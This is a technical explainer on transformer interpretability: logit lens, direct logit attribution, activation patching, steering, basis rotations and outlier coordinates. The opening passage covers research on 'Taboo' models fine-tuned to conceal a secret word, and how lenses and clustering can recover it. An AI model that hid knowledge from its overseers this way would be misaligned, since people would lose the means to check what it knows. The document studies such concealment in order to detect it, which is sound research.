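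When the prompt asked directly for the secret, the lens still helped with the gender and encoded-instruction models, but no method helped much with Taboo. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse without retrieving the word, so the hidden states of most refusals don't contain it. The model still has the knowledge in its weights. A lens can only find information that the current prompt has brought into the residual stream, so a failed search on one prompt is little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

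*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) narrows the search by grouping layer-32 states from 21 Taboo models and keeping only the groups that contain states from the fine-tuned model and none from the original. It then compares each group's average with the token embeddings, which is close to a logit lens without the normalization. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one group had the secret word among its four best matches, and in 12 it was the best match. Someone who didn't know the secret word would still have to choose among the groups.

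### Erasure, compensation and unused information

Attribution can point to the wrong place even when every layer uses the same frame, for example because later layers can erase what an earlier one wrote. Suppose an early head in the toy model writes (2, 0) and a later network writes (−2, 0). Direct logit attribution lists their contributions to Paris as 2 and −2, so the cancellation is visible in the full list. But a ranking by contribution to Paris would still put the early head at the top, even though the later write cancels its direct effect on the output.

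The Taboo models appear to do something like this. In the model whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave the word a high probability around layers 30 to 37, but the model never output it. Cywiński and colleagues also report that fine-tuning strongly suppresses the secret English word in the output. The model still needed the erased information to produce hints. Another component can read what a layer writes before a later layer cancels it, and neither the final logits nor their breakdown would show this.

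Compensation causes a different error. A component's direct contribution describes the run that took place, and it may differ from the effect of removing the component. Normalization alone can cause this mismatch. With RMSNorm, the toy model's logits are 1.34 for Paris and 0.45 for Rome, of which the feed-forward network contributes 0.89 and 0. Subtracting those contributions predicts a logit of 0.45 for both cities without the network. But removing the network's write leaves the state (1, 1), which RMSNorm divides by a smaller scale. Both logits are then 1, so Rome's more than doubles even though the network contributed 0 to it.

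Other components can compensate as well. For example, a later network might write (2, 0) only if Paris is not already ahead. In the normal run it writes nothing and gets no attribution. If the first network is removed, this backup writes (2, 0) instead, and the answer stays the same. An experimenter who only tested removing either network alone would conclude that neither matters, and reading only the attributions would miss the backup.

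Finally, a model may contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues applied their classifiers to the questions the vision-language models got wrong. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the image tokens contained enough evidence for the correct answer. Because the classifiers make mistakes, they also ran them on images altered to make the relevant object more or less visible. Assuming the classifiers' error rates on these images are conservative, the evidence was available in at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's.

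These figures don't prove that the models didn't use the evidence, which may have had some influence but been outweighed by something else. But when the researchers increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors with detectable evidence twice as often as errors without it. We would expect roughly this result if the evidence was present and the model used too little of it.

### Activation patching as a check

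Activation patching, the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, can test a grid of readings. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one item and copies the hidden states from one run into the other, one cell at a time. The researcher can then compare the effect of each copy with the reading at that cell. The method also works on individual components, by copying the output of a single attention head or feed-forward network.

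Zahedi and colleagues patched the Dallas prompt with states from the same question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer at any layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the state at the last word, "is", had an effect only from layer 25 on. So the information that distinguishes the two questions passes from the city's name to the last word at around layer 25.

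A patch replaces everything in the state, so it shows that the cell matters but not which part of its content matters. In the lowest layers, copying the state above "Dallas" does little more than replace the name of the city. Zahedi and colleagues test one word at a time by editing the state along single directions. In prompts that ask for a country's capital, copying the whole state above the country's name from another prompt produced the other country's capital in 99% of cases. Replacing one country's J-lens direction with another's worked in 73% of cases at the best layer, while the same replacement with rows of the unembedding worked in 2% at that layer.

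With antonyms and translations, copying the whole state succeeded in 80 to 88% of cases, but neither kind of direction succeeded in more than 7%. The model clearly used information about the word in that cell, but neither lens's direction captured it.

Patching can also miss a cell that contains the information, because changing that cell may have no effect if a second cell contains a copy or another component compensates. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one, and both apply only to prompts like the pair tested.

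### What a reading predicts about steering

The plain logit lens is useful in at least one setting for choosing where to steer a model, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the model's output. Billa builds the vector by averaging the hidden states at one layer over prompts with a chosen answer, then subtracting the average over prompts with other answers. Adding the vector to the hidden states of those other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely.

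Billa compared the steering effect with alignment, measured as the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first. The comparison covered 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, on five models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The highest alignment at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama-8B, questions about continents reached an alignment of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target by 0.77. Where alignment stayed below 0.05, as in some sets about odd and even numbers, steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

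Direct logit attribution explains why this should work. A steering vector is one more write to the stream, and its direct effect on a token is its dot product with the token's read-out direction, after scaling. If the lens decodes the answers correctly, the states for different answers tend to differ along the read-out directions, so the difference between their averages tends to lie partly along those directions too. Billa's linear probes did not show which layers to steer, because they classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

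The choice of layer matters for the same reason. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered prompts about London toward "Paris". At layer 22, where alignment was 0.20, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering had no effect at layer 13, where alignment was zero, although this is the middle layer, which researchers often use by default. In four of five larger sets of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest alignment worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer found by exhaustive search. A tuned lens picked a worse layer than alignment did in those four sets and a better one in the fifth.

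The correlation partly reflects easy cases, since prompts with no alignment also show no steering effect. Among prompt sets with an alignment above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays at 0.84 or higher on three other models. Alignment and steering effect also both tend to rise with depth, and controlling for layer reduces the pooled correlation within prompt sets on Gemma-2-2B from 0.78 to 0.51. One prompt set about odd and even numbers barely responded to steering despite an alignment of 0.27, because the steering vector did not point toward the word "odd".

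One of Billa's measurements also looks wrong. On geography questions, a Qwen model's alignment drops to 0.002 at the last layer, where the logit lens should reproduce the model's own predictions. Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch in normalization, but there should be no mismatch at the last layer. Normalizing the final state twice could explain the drop. The main result relies on each prompt set's highest alignment, so a false drop at one layer would probably not affect it much.

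This kind of steering acts on the next token, which is also what the logit lens decodes. Zahedi and colleagues tested the direct path by taking a word's row of the unembedding, scaling it to the length of the state at the last position, and adding it to that state. From layers 6 to 8 onward, this made the word the model's top prediction in at least 90% of cases. Their failed replacements above the country's name used the same kind of direction. Rows of the unembedding can therefore change the model's prediction at a position while having almost no effect on a fact that later positions use.

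## When a change of basis alters a reading and when it does not

The logit lens takes dot products between the hidden state and the read-out directions. Rotating both together leaves these dot products unchanged, so the effect of a change of basis depends on which matrices rotate with the state. This section considers three cases: one rotation for the whole model, a different rotation at each layer, and the ordinary residual stream, which has no built-in rotation but whose layers can still move content from one direction to another.

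### One rotation for the whole model

We can change the basis of a trained model's residual stream with any orthogonal matrix Q. We multiply every embedding by Q, replace each matrix M that reads from the stream with MQᵀ, and replace each matrix O that writes to it with QO. The unembedding reads from the stream, so W_U becomes W_UQᵀ. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives the rule in this form. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that the resulting model computes the same function as the original.

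The proof goes up the model one layer at a time. Leave normalization aside for now, and suppose that the rebuilt model has the state Qh_ℓ wherever the original has h_ℓ. A matrix that reads this state produces

(MQᵀ)(Qh_ℓ) = Mh_ℓ

which is exactly what the original matrix produces. The attention weights and the neurons' activations are therefore the same in both models. The layer writes its result through a matrix that now includes Q, so the next state is

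Qh_ℓ + QF_ℓ(h_ℓ) = Qh_(ℓ+1)

The embeddings start out as Qh_0, so the relation holds at every layer. Applying the new unembedding to any of these states gives

(W_UQᵀ)(Qh_ℓ) = W_Uh_ℓ

By this equation, the model's predictions at the last layer do not change, and neither do the logit lens's readings at every earlier layer. Direct logit attribution does not change either, because each component's output and each read-out direction rotate together, which preserves their dot product.

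In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this by multiplying a random rotation into all the matrices of a trained model. The test loss, about 3.02 nats before the change, rose very slightly, by much less than it changes when the same model is trained from a different random seed. The proof therefore holds in practice despite rounding errors.

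So nobody can work out a model's basis from its outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public API for under $20, but only up to an unknown linear map. The paper also proved that no number of queries could remove this ambiguity entirely, because a rotated model would give the same outputs.

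### What normalization permits

Without normalization, Q would not even have to be a rotation. Carlini and colleagues show that any invertible matrix S would work, with S⁻¹ in place of Qᵀ. Normalization rules out most of these matrices because it divides by the length of the state, which a stretch changes and a rotation does not. For RMSNorm without a learned gain,

N(Qh) = Qh / σ(Qh) = Qh / σ(h) = QN(h)

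so normalizing and rotating give the same result in either order. The small constant in the denominator makes no difference, because the denominator still depends only on the state's length.

The learned gain can make a reading change with the basis. In the toy state (0.5, 1), a gain of 3 on the first coordinate put Paris ahead of Rome. Ignoring the division, if we rotate the model by 90 degrees counterclockwise but leave the gain where it is, the state becomes (−1, 0.5) and the gain turns it into (−3, 0.5). Paris's read-out direction is now (0, 1) and Rome's is (−1, 0), so the gain stretches Rome's axis instead of Paris's, and Paris gets 0.5 while Rome gets 3.

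We can allow any rotation by folding the normalization's gain into the matrices that read the normalized state. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, each reading matrix M becomes MG, and the normalization has no gain left. For the final normalization, this means using W_U G as the unembedding. Folding the gains correctly does not change the lens readings.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, found that if the gains stay in place and distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations left are those that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In the five public models Sweeney checked, a single normalization could have hundreds of ties between gains, but no two coordinates had equal gains in all of a model's normalizations. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs changed the logits of real RMSNorm models by about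 0.0001 at most. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its logits by more than 100.

LayerNorm commutes with fewer rotations than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean. This removes the state's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that map this direction to itself or its opposite commute with the subtraction. The toy model's 90-degree turn does neither. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) and then turning gives (1, 1), but turning and then subtracting gives (−2, 2). *KroQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing image generators, measures the mismatch on random vectors with 64 coordinates. Rotating a vector, normalizing it and rotating it back differed from normalizing it directly by at most 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, but by 0.92 for LayerNorm.

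Ashkboos and colleagues get around the restriction with a simple conversion that subtracts the mean from every embedding and from everything a layer writes to the stream. Every state then has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm has nothing to subtract and behaves like RMSNorm. The model's output stays the same, and any rotation is possible once the gains are folded. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion and points out that Q can also be a tall matrix with orthonormal columns, which moves the whole computation into a wider residual stream without changing its result.

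### A different rotation at each layer

nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, also describes an imaginary model on which the lens would fail. Each layer of this model arbitrarily rotates the previous layer's vector before doing anything else. The model performs the same computation as GPT-2 and loses no information, but multiplying its intermediate vectors by the unembedding gives meaningless results.

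To see why, let the stored state be h′_ℓ = Q_ℓh_ℓ, with a different rotation Q_ℓ for each layer. Layer ℓ undoes its rotation when it reads the state and applies the next layer's rotation when it writes. The old state must also move into the next layer's frame before the two can be added, so the skip path, which normally carries the state forward unchanged, needs a matrix of its own:

h′_(ℓ+1) = Q_(ℓ+1)Q_ℓᵀh′_ℓ + Q_(ℓ+1)F_ℓ(Q_ℓᵀh′_ℓ) = Q_(ℓ+1)h_(ℓ+1)

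Set Q_L to the identity, so that the last state is h_L as usual and the unembedding needs no change. The model's output is then the same as before. But with RMSNorm and folded gains, the lens at layer ℓ computes

W_UN(Q_ℓh_ℓ) = W_UQ_ℓN(h_ℓ)

instead of W_UN(h_ℓ). For a single token t, the score is w_t·Q_ℓN(h_ℓ), which equals (Q_ℓᵀw_t)·N(h_ℓ). The lens therefore scores the original state along a direction that belongs to no token in particular, except by coincidence. Replacing W_U with W_UQ_ℓᵀ restores the correct reading at layer ℓ. If Q_L is not the identity and the unembedding absorbs it, the lens computes W_UQ_LᵀQ_ℓN(h_ℓ), so only the rotation of layer ℓ relative to the last layer matters.

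A linear probe trained on the rotated states would do as well as before, because it could learn its old matrix multiplied by Q_ℓᵀ. Similarity measures that ignore rotation would not detect the problem either. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated states from layer 12 of a small Qwen model and compared them with the originals. The squared distance between the two sets grew to about 700,000, but they were still identical by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the states in each set are to one another. High CKA between a middle layer and the last layer therefore would not guarantee that the logit lens works.

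SliceGPT turns the thought experiment into a working model. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to shrink language models by deleting coordinates of the residual stream, which does little damage if those coordinates hardly vary. So they used principal component analysis to find a rotation that concentrates the variation in the first few coordinates. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the principal directions differed from block to block. They therefore gave every attention and feed-forward block its own rotation and inserted the matrix Q_(ℓ+1)Q_ℓᵀ on the skip path. This matrix can't be merged into the existing ones, so it adds some computation to every block.

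Up to this point the model's output is identical to the original's. Deleting the least important coordinates then compresses the model. With about a quarter of its parameters removed, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 retained 96% of its performance on a set of standard tasks, or 99% after some additional training. Even before the deletion, applying the plain logit lens to the rotated model would mean comparing states in one basis with an unembedding in another.

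The misaligned principal directions don't show that the original model stores the same token along different directions at different layers, because principal directions only track where the states vary most. If the toy model's early states vary mostly between Paris and London and its later states vary mostly between Rome and Berlin, the first principal direction turns by 90 degrees even though the direction for each city hasn't changed.

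### The toy model turned by 90 degrees

Suppose the four-city model stores one of its states rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and undoes the rotation before the unembedding. The rotation maps (x, y) to (−y, x), so the state (3, 1) is stored as (−1, 3). The model still predicts Paris, but the lens ranks Rome first.

| Token | Logit from (3, 1) | Probability | Logit from (−1, 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
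| Paris | 3 | 0.865 | −1 | 0.016 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.117 | 3 | 0.865 |
| Berlin | −1 | 0.016 | −3 | 0.002 |
| London | −3 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.117 |

The lens gives Rome exactly the probability that belongs to Paris. The rotation has only shuffled the probabilities among the cities, so the entropy is still 0.66 bits and can't be used to detect the error. The KL divergence from the correct distribution to the lens's distribution is 4.69 bits. These results depend on the toy vocabulary, in which a 90-degree rotation moves each city's read-out direction onto another city's.

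A smaller turn of 27 degrees is enough to change the top token. The arrow (3, 1) lies about 18 degrees above the Paris axis, and Rome overtakes Paris when the arrow passes 45 degrees.

Attribution goes wrong in the same way. The feed-forward network's write of (2, 0) was the largest contribution to Paris, but in the turned frame it becomes (0, 2). A researcher who uses the original read-out directions would credit the network with 2 for Rome and nothing for Paris. The attention write (0.5, 1.5) becomes (−1.5, 0.5), which looks like strong evidence against Paris. The embedding becomes (0.5, 0.5) and appears to contribute equally to the two cities.

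Adding up the three contributions to Paris reveals the error in this arrangement. They sum to −1, but the model's actual logit is 3, so either the writes and the unembedding are in different bases or a contribution is missing from the list.

### Ordinary residual networks

In an ordinary transformer, the skip path has no matrix on it, so the model could only imitate the layer-specific rotations if its layers did the turning themselves. Subtracting Q_ℓh_ℓ from Q_(ℓ+1)h_(ℓ+1) shows what layer ℓ would have to write:

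(Q_(ℓ+1) − Q_ℓ)h_ℓ + Q_(ℓ+1)F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The second term is the layer's usual output, expressed in the new basis. The first term subtracts the old state and adds a rotated copy of it. To rotate (3, 1) into (−1, 3), a layer of the toy model must add (−4, 2), which is about 1.4 times as long as the state.

A pre-norm layer can't do this exactly for every state. It receives the normalized state, so it writes the same vector for (3, 1) and (6, 2), although the second needs a write of (−8, 4). It could come close only if the states at that layer had roughly predictable lengths. Turning the whole stream would therefore take large writes and still be imprecise, with no obvious benefit to the model.

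nostalgebraist gives two related reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. The first is the residual connection. A layer that writes nothing leaves the state as it was, so representations tend to stay in the same basis unless there is some reason to switch. The second is weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training. It works much like a penalty on the sum of their squares, and many small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change with the same total. The model should therefore prefer to revise its state gradually over many layers.

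The second reason supports gradual change more than it supports a fixed basis. Turning a vector by 5 degrees moves it by only 0.087 times its length. If the penalty grows with the square of the change, a single 90-degree turn incurs a penalty of 2 units, while eighteen 5-degree turns incur a total of 0.14. Weight decay would then discourage an abrupt change of basis but do little to prevent a slow one.

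Even the preference for small steps is uncertain, because a layer's write passes through at least two matrices. If two weights a and b multiply to produce a change of size s, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2s. This grows in proportion to s rather than to its square, so splitting the turn into small steps does not reduce the total. On either calculation, turning the state adds more to the sum of squared weights than leaving it alone, which adds nothing. This is the part of the argument that favors a shared basis.

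The residual connection carries vectors through the model unchanged. Zahedi and colleagues use this to explain why adding a word's unembedding row at the last position makes the model predict that word. But the experiment shows only that a vector pointing in a read-out direction still points that way at the end of the model, not that the middle layers use that direction to store the word.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer may store a concept along whichever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. A change of basis in an ordinary transformer therefore happens one piece of content at a time, when a layer reads that content along one direction and writes it along another.

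For example, the toy model could have a third coordinate that none of the read-out directions use. An early layer writes (0, 0, 2), and later layers treat a positive third coordinate as "the answer is Paris". The logit lens gives each of the four cities a probability of a quarter. A later layer then reads the third coordinate and writes (2, 0, 0), which makes the state (2, 0, 2), and the lens ranks Paris first. Nothing has rotated, and the early content is still in the third coordinate. As in the Texas and Austin example, direct logit attribution credits only the later layer. But the contributions still add up to the real logit, so the check that exposed the turned frame passes here.

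GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the direction that marks "plasma" as the current token also predicts "plasma" as the next one. If the model kept the current token along that direction, it would tend to predict every word twice. It has to cancel or outweigh that component before the last layer, and a copy along some other direction is useful if later positions need information about the token. This may be part of the reason that the input token is no longer the top reading after a single layer.

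The argument from residual connections is even weaker for post-norm models such as the chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The normalization after each addition applies learned gains that scale coordinates by different amounts, so even a layer that adds nothing can change the direction of the state.

### Frames in separately trained models

If any rotation of a whole model computes the same function, there is no obvious reason for training to settle on one particular frame. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and a width of 512, each trained from a different random seed. McCann ran the same text through all nine and used a Procrustes fit to find the rotation R that best maps one copy's states onto another's.

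If two copies shared a frame, R would be close to the identity matrix I. The distance between the two, taken over all entries of the matrix, satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation in many dimensions this sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024, or 32. The average over 56 comparisons was 31.99. McCann also found that the angles by which the fitted rotations turn the space were distributed as in random rotations.

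These two tests can't prove that the rotations are random. Moving every coordinate along by one place would also give a distance of 32 and evenly spread angles, though it only relabels the coordinates. But McCann looked for the closest relabeling in each case, and it was only 7% closer to R than the identity was, about the same as for a random matrix. So the copies evidently don't share a frame, even if we ignore the order of their coordinates.

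It is less clear that the copies are identical apart from the rotation, as McCann describes them. Part of the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each state from a few of them. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others. In the upper layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average state. After the rotation, its reconstructions explained 85 to 99% of the variance. But in a much smaller model that McCann studied in the same way, an autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states. Good reconstruction may therefore mainly show that the rotation aligns the directions in which the states vary most.

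A more demanding test compares how individual features respond to the same text in two copies. The average correlation was below 0.08 at every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation explains a good part of the difference between the copies, but much of it remains unexplained.

The frame also changes as a single model trains. McCann compared layer 3 of one copy after 3,000 training steps with the same layer after 143,000. The rotation that best aligned them was 16.8 from the identity, roughly half the distance between separate copies, though this is only one comparison at one layer. Fine-tuning seems to change the frame much less. Sweeney found that in several families of models fine-tuned from the same base, 96 to 100% of the coordinates kept their places. Between two generations of Qwen models, which were pretrained separately, only small subsets of coordinates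 matched reliably.

None of this harms the logit lens within a single model. Training runs differ by a rotation of the whole model, and each copy's unembedding is trained in the same basis as its hidden states. Problems arise when a researcher combines parts of two models, such as by decoding one copy's hidden states with another's unembedding or adding one copy's steering vector to another. When McCann's steering vectors were transferred between the Pythia copies without correction, they changed the receiving model's output more than the source model's, which suggests that they disrupted the receiving model rather than steering it.

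### Coordinates that are not arbitrary

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be unexpected if the basis were completely arbitrary, because a large feature would then point in a random direction and spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 to explain these large values. In their model, which had about 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values.

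The main measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few values in a set are far larger than the rest. If a state's features pointed in random directions, its coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The real states had a much higher kurtosis. Randomly rotating the same states lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values belonged to particular coordinates.

A model with a version of RMSNorm that works identically in every basis also had extreme values, so LayerNorm's individual treatment of coordinates isn't needed to produce them. Another possible cause was that computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely, so a model may benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every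 layer, and the other used a separate rotation for each connection to the stream. Both learned as well as a normal model, and the kurtosis of the stream was about 3 in both, so a model evidently doesn't need special coordinates to work well.

In the model with a single shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers compute. With separate rotations, only slight traces of them remained. The extreme values therefore seem to build up when all layers compute in the same coordinates.

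The researchers mainly suspect Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Rotating the stream would change which numbers count as individual weights, so Adam would train the rotated model differently even though both versions can compute the same functions. The researchers call this conclusion provisional because they reached it by elimination and did not train a comparison model with an optimizer that treats all directions alike.

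A model can have special coordinates even if its frame looks random from one training run to the next. A few dozen coordinates out of more than a thousand can behave unusually, and they need not be the same ones in each run. They would barely affect a distance averaged over the whole space.

They also do little to make the logit lens reliable. If the optimizer favors the same coordinates at every layer, the layers' representations could stay more similar, but the lens works only if the information about each token lies along that token's read-out direction, which usually involves many coordinates. An extreme value can stay in coordinate 17 from the first layer to the last while the content that predicts "Paris" moves from one direction to another.

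## Why a scrambled state reads as noise

The toy model's turned state read as "Rome" because, in only two dimensions, a turned state is likely to point close to some token's read-out direction. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it usually isn't close to any of them, so the lens's ranking depends on small accidental overlaps between the state and the read-out directions.

We can estimate these overlaps by assuming that every read-out direction has length 1, the directions are spread evenly over the space, the final normalization has no gain, and the rotation is random. Real models meet none of these conditions exactly.

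### The size of the noise

A random rotation sends the state h to a random point on a sphere of radius |h|. Its cosine with a given read-out direction is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average is zero. To find the spread, treat the read-out direction as one axis of the space. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, and a random vector favors no axis, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the token's logit has a standard deviation of

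σ = |h| / √d

RMSNorm scales the state to length √d, which makes σ equal to 1. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact distribution of the angles and shows that it is already close to normal in five dimensions.

A single logit of size σ is unremarkable, but the lens displays the largest of V logits. The chance that a normal draw exceeds xσ shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Among V draws, we expect about one above xσ when V·e^(−x²/2) = 1, so the largest is roughly

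σ√(2 ln V)

This treats the logits as independent, which is only approximately true because the model computes tens of thousands of them from far fewer numbers. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) gives some support for this approximation by proving that the angles between a fixed number of random directions become independent as the dimension grows.

A token stands out from the noise only if its cosine with the state exceeds √(2 ln V / d). For a width of 768 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this threshold is about 0.17, or 80 degrees. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, it is about 0.08, or 86 degrees. A token can therefore rank first even when the state is nearly at right angles to it. The formula sets the threshold slightly high. For GPT-2's vocabulary it gives 4.7σ, while the largest of that many random logits is typically about 4.2σ and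 exceeds 4.7σ in roughly 8% of cells.

Statisticians face the same problem when they search for correlations. Cai and colleagues estimate that 50 unrelated variables with 30 observations each can produce a correlation as high as 0.615 by chance. A researcher who scans 1,000 cells of a GPT-2 grid for a striking token is searching 50 million logits, which raises the threshold to about 6σ. The threshold is lower for a token chosen in advance. Under pure noise, every rank is equally likely, so that token reaches the top 500 in about 1% of cells.

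Noise also has a characteristic entropy. If the logits are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the softmax over a vocabulary of V tokens has an entropy of about log₂V − 0.72σ² bits, provided σ is well below √(2 ln V). For σ = 1 and Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, this is 14.2 bits, close to the value of about 14 bits that Wendler and colleagues found in the first half of Llama-2's layers. A state that stores its information in directions not aligned with the unembedding vectors would give the same value, so the match doesn't show that those layers lack information.

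### A worked case

Suppose a state in a model of width 768 has a cosine of 0.3 with the right token. That token's logit is 0.3 × √768 = 8.3σ, well above the 4.7σ floor, so the token ranks first. After a full random rotation, the token's logit is another random draw and its expected rank is about 25,000, even though the rotation loses no information.

A partial turn leaves some of the signal. If the state turns by an angle θ toward a random perpendicular direction, the token's expected logit is multiplied by cos θ. The background stays the same size, because new accidental overlaps replace the old ones as they shrink. The token's expected logit falls to the noise floor when cos θ = 4.65/8.3 = 0.56, or θ near 56 degrees.

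| Turn | Expected logit of the right token | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.3σ | 1 |
| 45° | 5.9σ | 1 |
| 56° | 4.7σ | 1, but not reliably |
| 65° | 3.5σ | about 12 |
| 70° | 2.8σ | about 110 |
| 80° | 1.4σ | about 3,700 |
| 90° | 0 | about 25,000 |

At 56 degrees the token still ranks first about 70% of the time, because the floor is a conservative estimate and the token's own logit varies by chance. A token that starts with a cosine of 0.2 reaches the floor after only 33 degrees. In the model of width 4,096, a cosine of 0.3 is 19σ, and the token reaches the floor after about 75 degrees. In wider models, a token therefore stays above the floor through more rotation if it starts at the same cosine, though it may not.

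Small turns add up fastest when they all go in the same direction. Twelve turns of 5 degrees in one plane total 60 degrees, enough to push the token below the floor. If each 5-degree turn goes in a new random direction, it takes about 150 turns to reach 56 degrees.

### Errors in attribution

Direct logit attribution creates more of these accidents because it computes a separate dot product for every component. A model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has 157 components, counting the feed-forward networks and the embedding. If each component writes a vector of length s in a frame unrelated to the unembedding, its contribution to a chosen token's logit is noise with a standard deviation of s/√d. The largest of the 157 contributions, in absolute value, is typically about 2.9 times that size, so the top-ranked component will look important even if none of them has anything to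 do with the token.

Adding up contributions also adds up their errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of n of them is typically √n times as large as a single error, or 12.5 times for all 157 components. A real contribution of five standard deviations would stand out in the list but be hard to detect in the total. If the misread writes point in similar directions, their errors stop canceling, and the total error can grow in proportion to n.

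In an ordinary transformer, components' writes reach the unembedding without being rotated, so an off-axis write does change the token's logit slightly, and the calculated change is correct. But that small change is not evidence of what the component is for.

### Bias: the same tokens on every prompt

The assumption that read-out directions spread evenly holds for most pairs of tokens. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the cosines between token embeddings in several pretrained models and found that 95 to 99.9% of pairs were within 0.1 of zero. *Representational Capacity* (2026) attributes this to the embeddings' random starting values, which are nearly orthogonal and which training largely preserves. It cautions that models with a shared embedding and unembedding have a different structure. But tokens also have close neighbors. *LLaCO* found an average cosine of 0.23 to 0.49 between a token and its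 nearest neighbor, compared with about 0.15 for random directions at a width of 768.

Noise can look meaningful when tokens have similar vectors. If a token reaches 4.5σ by chance, another token with a cosine of 0.8 to it has an expected logit of 3.6σ, or about ninth place. The top ten could then contain two forms of the same word, and a reader might take the repetition as confirmation.

Differences in length have a larger effect. Suppose 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 read-out directions were twice as long as the rest. Their logits would vary twice as much, and one of the 100 would come first in about 80% of random readings. Their logits would still average zero, but the softmax exponentiates them, so a high logit raises a token's probability more than an equally low one reduces it. If the ordinary tokens' logits had a standard deviation of 1, each of the 100 would get about 4.5 times as much probability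 as an ordinary token on average.

Hidden states are also uneven, because states from unrelated prompts share some content. We can write a state as m + v, where m is the average over many prompts and v is the part that varies. The token's logit is then w_t·m + w_t·v. Averaging readings over many prompts shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the first term is a bias. A fixed rotation moves m to another direction, so the bias remains but favors a different set of tokens.

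An outlier coordinate can dominate m. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is always 20 times as large as a typical one, the upper end of what Dettmers observed. It would then account for 34% of the state's squared length. After normalization, with σ = 1, the fixed part of the logits has a standard deviation of 0.59 and the varying part has one of 0.81. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the varying part's standard deviation to 0.08 but leaves the fixed part unchanged.

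Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates bias from noise in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They took the last-layer states of eight models on 50,000 text fragments and set every coordinate except the outliers to zero. With only its 36 outliers, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted " the" 15,272 times. With 36 random coordinates instead, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens, nearly as many as the full model, but was right less than 0.1% of the time. With the outliers, it was right 4.7% of the time, because common words are often correct.

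In most of the models, the outliers help with prediction. Removing them from Pythia-12B lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. But most of the last layer's outlier coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. This is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding's weights suit the last layer's pattern of large values, and an earlier layer may have large values in other coordinates. Belrose and colleagues raise the same concern.

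These coordinates probably come from the optimizer. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, and the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a test of that idea. A small model (12 million parameters) had no special coordinates when it was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

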